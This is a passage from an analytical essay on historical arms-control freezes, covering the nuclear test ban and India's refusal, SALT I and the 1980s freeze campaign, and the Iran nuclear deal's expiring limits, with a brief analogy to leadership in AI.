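The 1995 decision is at most part of the explanation for these failures. The 2015 failure is more closely connected to it than the later ones, because the United States blocked the outcome over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which was part of the deal for the extension. In 2022 the immediate obstacle was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2026 it was Iran.

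The drafting in 2026 is better evidence of lost leverage. The five nuclear states disagreed about much else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final draft called only for a "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. If the treaty's next 25 years had depended on a majority vote, the nuclear states would have had more reason to leave some commitments in. The draft would also have introduced structured discussions of the nuclear states' own reports at the next conference, in 2031. After 31 years, the members still had not secured even this modest form of the accountability Dhanapala had in mind.

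### A freeze on testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military or civil, of any size. It does not limit warheads, and it permits computer simulation and laboratory work on weapons. The states that signed it in 1996 had conducted very different numbers of tests, though published counts vary slightly because some compilers count simultaneous explosions separately.

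| State | Tests before the treaty opened | Tests since | Last test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 0 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 0 | 1990 | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | 0 | 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 0 | 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 0 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1 | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |
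| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |

By 1996 the United States had carried out about half of all nuclear tests. Ten more would have increased its total by 1 per cent and China's by 22 per cent, while India, which had tested once, would have gone from one test to eleven. States also tend to learn more from early tests than from later ones. China exploded a full-scale hydrogen bomb on its sixth test, so a state that stops after one may lack a capability it could have gained with a few more.

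States with long testing records could also keep learning from them. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports that since 1994 the United States has replaced underground explosions with supercomputer modelling and other advanced tools, at a cost of billions of dollars, and that its government certifies the arsenal every year on that basis. Computer models of warheads have to be checked against measurements from real explosions, so a state that has tested only once has little to check its models against, however good its computers are.

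France and China collected more test data before they stopped testing. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) describes how both announced during the talks that they needed some final tests, which strained the negotiations. China tested within days of the treaty extension in May 1995. France, which had already carried out 204 tests, ran a last series of six, partly to calibrate its simulations.

### India's refusal

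India was one of the earliest supporters of a test ban. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing in 1954, and in 1993 India supported the decision to begin negotiations. By 1996, however, its government wanted the ban to include a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons by an agreed date. It also objected that a ban on explosions alone left the nuclear states free to improve their weapons in laboratories. The date was the more important demand because it would have made the nuclear states' advantage temporary. Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 plan had given them 22 years to disarm.

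The nuclear states refused, and India blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had a veto. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Assembly that her country would never sign the treaty, which she called unequal.

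She also objected to the rule on entry into force. The treaty takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. India was on the list although it had already announced that it would not sign. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India saw the rule as a way of putting pressure on it. The complaint is reasonable on procedural grounds, since the other states had gone around India's veto in Geneva and then made the treaty depend on its ratification. But the rule could not bind India without its consent, and in practice it allowed any one of the 44 states, including India, to keep the ban from taking effect.

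India's motives were mixed. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test in the Rajasthan desert, and Washington pressed India to call it off. India eventually tested in May 1998, exploding five devices on two days, and then announced a moratorium. Like France and China, it collected data before stopping, though on a smaller scale. It is uncertain whether this was enough data. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to prepare the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield. The government denied this. India would have to test again to settle the question because it lacks the records that a state with hundreds of tests could consult.

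### What the ban costs the leaders

The usual reply to India is that the ban restrains the nuclear states too. Hall notes that they kept testing underground after 1963 to develop new weapons. Without explosions, they cannot be confident in a radically new design. A ban in the 1960s would have denied them many of the compact warheads that allow one missile to hit several targets. Since 1992 the United States has relied on designs it had already tested. The warheads age, and some American experts want to resume underground tests to make sure they still work.

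This is a real sacrifice, and it means the ban can stop a lead from widening. Trailing states may still be able to build a simple atomic bomb without testing it. The United States used its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. But a newcomer can hardly obtain a reliable hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile without test explosions, and India wanted one because its rival China already had them.

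The two sacrifices are still unequal. The leaders gave up improvements to arsenals that could already destroy any opponent, whereas India was asked to give up the step that would have brought it closer to China. An earlier American halt in the arms race would have been a larger concession, because by 1996 the ban mostly confirmed a decision to stop testing that the United States, Russia and Britain had already made for themselves. India could therefore fairly ask for more in return. A disarmament date was a relevant request, though a timetable that all five nuclear states could verify would have been very hard to write.

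### Testing since October 2025

The ban has not taken effect. In total, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, including 35 of the 44 whose ratification it needs, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Of the nine whose ratification is missing, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. In September 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said the withdrawal had restored the balance and that Russia still observed its moratorium on nuclear testing, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*.

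In late October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the American military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the military, is responsible for nuclear tests, and that some observers thought Trump meant missile tests. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another party carried out a full nuclear test, and Russian authorities were told to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya in case it was needed.

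American officials have since explained the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). He cited a magnitude 2.75 event in China on 22 June 2020, which he said was almost certainly an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the accusation a lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But the Vienna organisation's monitors can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and another American official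 said the Chinese tests had yields in the hundreds of tons.

The allegation describes the danger a freeze poses to a leader, that a trailing state may catch up secretly while the leader keeps its word. The public evidence does not settle whether this has happened. On-site inspections could help, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, and neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it. For now, the United States is working on better detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives that should help the country recognise muffled tests of this kind.

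In March 2026 the State Department said it had not decided on a testing programme but did not rule out underground explosions. Opponents of such tests within the United States mainly argue that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. In making this argument, they concede much of what India said in 1996. Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that experts agreed other countries would respond this way.

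## The 1972 missile freeze and the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cap the American and Soviet arsenals, but the two countries negotiated limits between themselves. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, which froze their long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept more launchers, but each government could cite figures showing that its own country was behind. A similar dispute divided Americans in the 1980s, when campaigners proposed a much broader freeze.

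### Unequal numbers for five years

The agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the launchers on submarines (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *SALT I*). The ICBM figures below come from the State Department (1972), which submitted the agreement to Nixon that June.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
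|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, 1972 base level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its base level for submarines only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, so the totals would stay roughly the same. The United States had agreed to have 73 per cent as many launchers as the Soviet Union, slightly more than the share Japan's navy had wanted in 1921.

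Even the base level was open to dispute. Soviet negotiators claimed 48 missile submarines at sea or under construction, with 768 launchers. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, from June 1972, William Hyland of the National Security Council staff calculated from a CIA official's estimates that the Soviet Union would need four more boats to reach 741 launchers. If those estimates were right, the Soviet Union could expand its fleet slightly before it had to scrap anything.

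### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The American government gave up very little that it had planned to build. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said that the United States had no intention of building more land-based missiles and could not launch a new type of missile submarine before 1978, even with a maximum effort. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62.

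The agreement also left out the weapons in which the United States led. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers. The Americans were also fitting their missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. New Minuteman missiles would raise the number of warheads on American ICBMs from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding a launcher, and Poseidon submarine missiles could carry ten warheads each.

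Kissinger's office expected critics to reply that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the freeze kept the United States from catching up in launchers. This was a good objection, because a freeze protects a lead in the weapons it covers while it is in force, but a lead in other weapons lasts only until the rival develops them too. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973. By June 1979 it had 752 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, compared with 1,046 American ones, according to official declarations reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

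The two governments had also discussed limits on MIRVs, and each proposed a ban that suited it. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, which it could monitor from outside. It had already tested its own MIRVs, so the ban would have stopped the Soviet programme at an earlier stage than the American one, much as the 1996 test ban would have stopped India's nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment, which would have let it keep testing, but it refused the inspections needed to check factories.

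The Soviet government did not consider itself ahead in submarines, even with 950 launchers to the Americans' 710. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, counted British and French boats with the American ones, for a NATO total of 50 submarines and 800 launchers. He complained that bases abroad let American submarines reach their patrol areas sooner, and said that the Soviet allowance "only partially compensates" for the imbalance. He also claimed a right to build more if America's allies did. The United States rejected all of this. In the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, Nixon's advisers expected Moscow to use the allied boats to justify the unequal numbers, but wrote that Washington could not acknowledge their relevance in any agreement. The two governments could accept the same figures without agreeing on who was behind.

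American critics of the agreement disputed the baseline for judging it. Kissinger's office compared it with what would happen without an agreement, and by that standard the United States had done well. A 1972 critique republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American defence research institute, compared it with the balance in 1969, when the talks began, and the United States had lost ground quickly since then. Kissinger's baseline is better for deciding whether to sign, because refusing the agreement would not have brought back the 1969 balance. But the critic had a point about the future, since the agreement let Soviet missiles keep improving.

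The freeze was set to last only five years, which made the inequality easier to accept. The Soviet Union had first proposed 18 months. The United States could not have built new submarines during those five years anyway, and its first submarine of the new type would be ready at about the time the limits expired. A narrative published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the agreement a "holding action" that gave the two governments time for further talks.

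On the same day as the Interim Agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty of unlimited duration that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. American negotiators warned that the United States might have grounds to leave that treaty if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a successor, but the United States did not leave the treaty at that point. Both governments announced that they would continue to observe the expired agreement's limits.

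### Jackson's demand for equality

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was willing to let the five-year agreement pass but did not want it to set a precedent. His amendment to the resolution approving it asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He did not think a lead in warheads or bombers could make up for a permanent shortage of launchers, because that lead might disappear.

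The Nixon administration accepted numerical equality as a goal after Jackson dropped a separate proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union undertook a large build-up. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The House accepted the amended resolution later that month by 308 votes to 4. Officials still denied that the 1972 numbers were a defeat. The speaker at a 1973 American briefing, published by the European history archive CVCE (2003), said both sides had frozen their forces at levels they could foresee over the five years anyway.

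At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* on the meeting refers to a principle of "equality and equal security" and sets a term from October 1977 to the end of 1985. As Firmage and Henry point out, the Soviet Union accepted ceilings that left out the British and French forces and the American aircraft in Europe that could strike Soviet territory. In return, the United States did not insist on equality in the largest missiles, which only the Soviet Union had.

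Both countries could accept equal limits because the ceiling was high. In June 1979 the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers, including bombers in storage, and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. A limit of 2,400 would have let the United States add 117 and required the Soviet Union to remove 104. The two countries signed the SALT II treaty, which contained these ceilings, that month. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, but both sides said they would respect its limits. The United States renounced that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

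### Forsberg's call for a complete halt

By the end of the 1970s, American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a researcher who had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, urged them to ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that "the great majority of the American people" would then agree with them. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as saying she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral".

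Her proposal went far beyond launchers. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, both countries would stop:

- producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons;
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling warheads;
- testing, producing and deploying missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads;
- testing, producing and deploying new types of nuclear bombers, or more of the existing types.

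Under Forsberg's proposed freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union could repair old weapons or replace them with others of the same kind. Forsberg thus tried to avoid the main weakness of the 1972 agreement, under which both sides kept adding warheads to a fixed number of launchers. A ban on flight tests would also make each side gradually less sure that its missiles could hit small protected targets, and so less willing to use them in a first strike.

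Campaigners argued that it was the right time for a freeze because the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. Their national committee called this parity an unprecedented chance to stop without either side gaining a significant advantage (Texas Observer, 1982). If neither country was ahead, a freeze had no lead to lock in. Campaigners also thought the opportunity would pass, because both countries could build missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles in their silos, which would give each a reason to fire first in a crisis. Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a halt would keep parity and prevent this danger.

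### Reagan's objection

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a "mutual and verifiable freeze" followed by reductions, and other members introduced it in the House. Three weeks later President Ronald Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". In a poll that April, 74 per cent of Americans supported a verifiable freeze by both sides.

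Administration officials and other critics argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up of the previous decade. During those years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of ICBM, while the United States had deployed none. A freeze would stop the American response, including the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and the B-1 bomber.

The gap was widest in Europe. The Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles, including the new SS-20, that could hit America's allies, and the United States had no comparable missiles there. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles starting in late 1983 unless negotiations made this unnecessary. A freeze before then would have left the Soviet Union with about 600 of these missiles in the region and the United States with none.

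Critics also thought a freeze would remove the Soviet incentive to cut. The Soviet Union might be satisfied with the frozen levels, and the United States would already have given up the new weapons it could have offered to cancel in exchange for reductions. This is the commitment problem as the trailing state faces it. Reagan therefore supported an alternative resolution by Jackson and Senator John Warner, under which the two countries would first cut to equal, much lower levels and then freeze.

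A further objection was that the balance could shift during the freeze even if the two forces started out equal. Forsberg's proposal did not restrict air defences or the means of finding submarines, so the Soviet Union could go on improving both while American bombers and missiles stayed the same.

### The campaign's reply

Supporters of the freeze answered that the United States had more strategic warheads, more bombers with larger payloads, and a substantial lead in cruise missiles. Both countries could destroy each other's cities many times over, so supporters considered small differences in particular weapons unimportant. They expected the Soviet Union to match any new American missiles, which would leave both countries less safe.

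The campaigners said that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the two superpowers, which the freeze would preserve. This was a fair answer to the military concern, since American submarine missiles could already reach the targets that the new missiles in Europe would cover. It was less convincing to anyone who doubted that an American president would fire the submarine missiles to defend West Germany. It also did not explain what would persuade the Soviet Union to scrap its missiles after the freeze.

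Campaigners thought that Soviet air defences would do little to reduce America's ability to retaliate, and that no foreseeable Soviet programme threatened American submarines. The House of Representatives took the objection more seriously and added air defences and threats to submarines to its 1983 version of the freeze. This made the freeze fairer but harder to negotiate and verify.

### How each side could call itself behind

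The two governments had built different kinds of forces, so no single total could show which one led. The table's launcher and bomber figures come from the official declarations of June 1979. The warhead and throw-weight figures are rounded estimates for the early 1980s. Throw-weight is the total load that a country's missiles can carry.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who could claim to be behind |
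|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM and submarine launchers | 1,710 | 2,348 | United States |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | Soviet Union |
| Strategic warheads | about 9,000 | 7,000 to 8,000 | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | about 2 million kg | over 5 million kg | United States |
| Intermediate-range missiles for Europe, before late 1983 | none | about 600 | United States |

The European figure depends on whether British and French missiles are counted. The two countries had 162, and in December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce Soviet missiles in Europe to that number. The United States refused because the British and French forces belonged to other governments and the offer would still have left it with no such missiles of its own in Europe.

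The right measure depends on how a war might be fought. The Soviet Union's 308 heaviest missiles could carry ten warheads each, enough to aim nearly three at every American ICBM silo, so an American planner worried about silos had good reason to look at throw-weight. But the same attack could not destroy submarines at sea, which carried thousands of American warheads. For deterrence, the relevant measure was how much each country could destroy after being attacked, and both could destroy far more than deterrence required.

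By the same reasoning, a Soviet planner could feel threatened. The Soviet Union had a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles than the United States did, and the planned American weapons would be accurate enough to hit their silos. Soviet officials also had reason to fear American technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* states that the United States had generally been ahead, for example in building the first nuclear submarines and solid-fuel missiles.

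Who leads therefore depends on the measure chosen, which also complicates claims about who leads in AI. *SALT II*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, described the same division in the debate on that treaty. The treaty's supporters believed the two forces were equal overall and small gaps did not matter, while its opponents thought the United States was falling behind and even small gaps mattered. More accurate counts could not have settled this, because the two camps disagreed about what the weapons were for.

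Rough parity makes a freeze fairer, but each side can still find a measure by which it is behind and see the agreement as locking in the other's lead. Negotiators can address this by letting each side keep a different advantage, as they did in 1972, but such a bargain lasts only while both sides consider the advantages comparable.

### Votes in Congress and offers from Moscow

On 5 August 1982, after heavy lobbying by the White House, the House voted 204 to 202 against a freeze followed by reductions. It then supported Reagan's alternative, which put reductions before a freeze. That November, versions of the freeze were on 28 state and local ballots and won in 25.

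The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but with so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment required the freeze to end if the two countries did not achieve reductions within a specified time. This was the debate's best answer to the fear that the Soviet Union would keep its advantages indefinitely, because the United States could then start building again. The threat to do so would have been credible only if the United States had kept its factories and engineers ready during the freeze.

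The Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October 1983 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment. Some senators preferred a "build-down", in which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. This would have let the United States modernise its forces while the total number of warheads fell.

Soviet leaders also proposed freezes. In February 1981 Brezhnev proposed a moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe during talks, and in March 1982 he announced that he had stopped deploying them in the European part of the Soviet Union. Both offers would have kept the Soviet lead in Europe if NATO had cancelled its deployment in response. In May 1982 Brezhnev proposed a freeze on strategic weapons as soon as talks began. The Soviet Union submitted a resolution for a comprehensive freeze to the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly adopted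 it that December by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions.

The superpowers had taken the opposite positions in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, which refused because the freeze would leave it inferior. This reversal is a good reason to check who is ahead, and by which measure, when a government proposes a freeze. It does not prove that either government was insincere, since a freeze in 1964 would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union more than the United States.

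### The treaty of 1987

The Soviet Union walked out of the talks on European missiles when the first American ones arrived in November 1983. The two countries later resumed negotiations, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The treaty eliminated the Soviet lead in these missiles, which a freeze in 1982 could have preserved.

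The result supports part of Reagan's case. It shows that a leading state can agree to give up its whole lead, and that a freeze at existing levels was not the only alternative to an arms race. Once the American missiles were in place, the Soviet Union also had something to gain from a deal, especially the removal of weapons that could reach its territory within minutes. It had refused in 1981, when Reagan offered to cancel missiles that the United States had not yet deployed.

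But the treaty does not show that a freeze would have prevented such cuts. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops without asking for anything in return, so he might have removed the missiles even under a freeze. Public pressure may also have helped persuade the American government to negotiate. Reagan announced new talks on strategic weapons in May 1982, when the campaign was growing quickly.

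The treaty also covered only a small part of the two arsenals and left the disagreement over strategic forces unresolved, including the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles that Reagan had cited against the freeze. A good result in 1987 also does not show that the risk taken in 1983 was worth it. The two countries held no nuclear arms talks for more than a year after the Soviet walkout, and nobody could have known then that the Soviet leader after next would want an agreement.

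## The Iran nuclear deal and its expiring limits

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits were to end after ten to 25 years. The other parties to the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

The deal limited the nuclear program of Iran, the trailing state, and placed no limits on the states that demanded this, five of which had nuclear weapons. Iran had already renounced such weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 it also gave up, for a time, most of the equipment and material that would have let it build a weapon quickly.

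### What ended and when

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Power reactors usually need less than 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. The table lists the main limits in *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The periods ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect.

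| Subject | Limit on Iran | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Research on newer centrifuges | Four types with uranium, in small numbers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas | 15 years | January 2031 |
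| Enrichment sites | Natanz only, with none at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Extracting plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Centrifuge parts | Monitoring by the IAEA | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore | Monitoring by the IAEA | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Work on bomb designs and detonators | None without approval | No end | – |

The limits on centrifuges loosened in steps. After the eighth year, Iran could make two advanced types, up to 200 of each per year, but without rotors, the parts that spin. Six months later it could test up to 30 of each. After the tenth year it could build complete machines at the same rate.

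Two inspection duties also had no end date. Iran would tell the IAEA early about any new nuclear plant. It would also apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and ask its parliament to ratify it.

### What Iran received

Iran received most of its compensation on the day the deal took effect. Once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first cuts, the United Nations and the EU ended their main sanctions, and the United States stopped applying its own to Iranian oil, banking and shipping. The deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), also promised help rebuilding a research reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium. Because both sides acted at the same time, they avoided the dispute over who should act first that had divided Baruch and Gromyko.

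The American concession was easier to reverse than it looked, because the United States stopped applying sanctions but would seek to repeal the laws behind some of them only in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran could also reverse part of its own concession. It filled the core vessel of the old Arak reactor with concrete, but it put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of scrapping them.

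### A temporary cap on one country

The end dates let Iran's government present the limits as a temporary stage. The deal described them as voluntary and said that a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards commercial enrichment would follow. If the deal was carried out successfully, the other parties would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council would close its file on Iran's programme in October 2025.

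These promises also helped justify the inequality. Japan and Germany enriched uranium without such limits, so the other parties needed a reason to treat Iran differently. The reason was the weapons programme that American officials and the IAEA believe Iran ran until late 2003. Such conduct can justify a period of closer control, but it is a poor argument for permanently lower status. Without the end dates, the deal would have been harder to sign and defend.

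Iran's consent was still less than free, because it was negotiating under heavy sanctions. Whether relief from them was a real benefit depends on whether they were justified. Lifting them compensated Iran if they were a fair penalty for breaking nuclear rules, but if they were merely pressure, the other parties were only withdrawing a threat. In either case, Iran gained by being allowed to keep enriching uranium within limits, since the Security Council had ordered it to suspend enrichment in 2006. But the text recognised only a right to peaceful nuclear energy, not a specific right to enrich.

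The procedure for settling disputes over inspections favoured the West. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight parties could decide by five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes between them, so they could overrule Iran, Russia and China. The process could take up to 24 days.

### Break-out time

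American negotiators used break-out time to measure the deal. This is the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Roughly,

T = W / (n × r)

where n is the number of centrifuges, r is the separation work that each does in a year, and W is the work needed to turn the available stock into material for one bomb. The deal kept n and r low for ten years and W high for fifteen.

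The deal cut the number of installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). If all the centrifuges had been equally productive, this cut alone would have tripled the break-out time from 2–3 months to 6–9 months. The rest of the increase to a year had to come from the smaller stock of enriched uranium. The 300 kg of gas that Iran could keep contained only 7.4 kg of U-235, and the IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kg. Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

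The enrichment level matters because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the heavier isotope for each atom of U-235. At 3.67 per cent enrichment there are 26, and at 60 per cent there is less than one. A country with a stock at 60 per cent has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

The next table combines predictions that President Barack Obama made in 2015 with later American estimates from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) and its 2026 edition.

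| Period | Break-out time |
|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to 2026, if both sides kept the deal | At least 1 year |
| 2029 to 2031, as predicted in 2015 | Between almost zero and a few months |
| March 2022, after Iran had exceeded the limits | As little as 1 week |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

The one-year target was a judgement about politics. The Congressional Research Service reports that Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said it was meant to leave enough time for an international response. The measure covered only plants the inspectors knew about, though American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also left out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which they estimated in 2015 would take about a year and could be done during enrichment.

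### Whether expiry only postponed the danger

Critics said that because the limits had end dates, Iran's best strategy was to wait. It could keep every promise, collect the sanctions relief, and after fifteen years lawfully have an industrial-scale enrichment programme with much faster machines. If each new centrifuge did five times the work of an old one, the same number of machines would cut a break-out time of one year to about ten weeks. Better inspection would not address this objection, because Iran could do all of this without cheating.

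The critics' best evidence came from Obama, who told NPR in April 2015 that by the thirteenth to fifteenth year Iran might have advanced centrifuges and a break-out time "almost down to zero". John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, was among those who cited the remark as a sign of weakness, according to BTPM (2015). *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment*, in The Times of Israel, reported that a State Department spokeswoman disputed that reading. Obama also told NPR that the deal bought 13 to 15 years with a break-out time of at least a year, but the limits guaranteed a break-out time that long for only ten years.

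Critics also objected that most of the dates were fixed in advance and did not depend on Iran's conduct. Some sanctions relief was due by the eighth year even if the IAEA had not found the programme to be peaceful, though such a finding could have brought it forward. The negotiators could have made this relief conditional on the finding, but Iran would then have had to trust its rivals not to obstruct it.

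Obama mainly replied by comparing the deal with having no deal. He asked why it was a bad deal if break-out time grew for 15 years and then returned to its present level. TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015) quoted the remark, from an interview that August. Without an agreement, Iran was already two to three months from a bomb's worth of material and was installing better machines. The delay was also valuable in itself because Iran's government or its aims might change.

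This is a good answer if the only alternative was no deal, but it doesn't show that the end dates were the best ones available. Iran's break-out time in 2031 might also have been near zero, which is worse than the two to three months of 2015. Supporters relied on inspections, which they said would continue after the limits ended. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, argued in 2021 that monitoring would almost certainly expose an attempt to break out, and so make one unlikely, even with a break-out time of less than a year.

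Inspections, however, would have weakened as the limits ended. The inspectors' right to daily access at Natanz and the 24-day procedure were both due to expire after fifteen years. The Additional Protocol would have continued to apply only if Iran's parliament ratified it or the government kept applying it voluntarily. The permanent duties would probably still have helped to reveal a secret plant, but they would have done much less to provide time for a response.

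### The American exit and the return of sanctions

Iran at first kept to the deal's main limits. According to a report to the Security Council, reproduced by Iran Watch, Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz and had not enriched uranium above 3.67 per cent. President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and it restored its sanctions. Among other objections, he called the deal's end dates unacceptable.

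Iran waited more than a year before its first breach of the deal, which the IAEA recorded in July 2019. It then enriched more uranium to higher levels with faster centrifuges, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required. By 2022 its break-out time had fallen to about a week, roughly seven years before Obama had expected it to get that short.

Iran could store or export its uranium again, but it would keep what it had learned from running advanced centrifuges. State Department officials said that because of this knowledge, Iran's break-out time would stay below a year even if it returned to all its limits.

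The deal gave the two sides different remedies. Iran could respond to renewed sanctions by ceasing to keep its own commitments. The other parties could use a procedure known as snapback, which worked in four steps:

1. A party told the Security Council that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old UN sanctions lifted.
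3. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.
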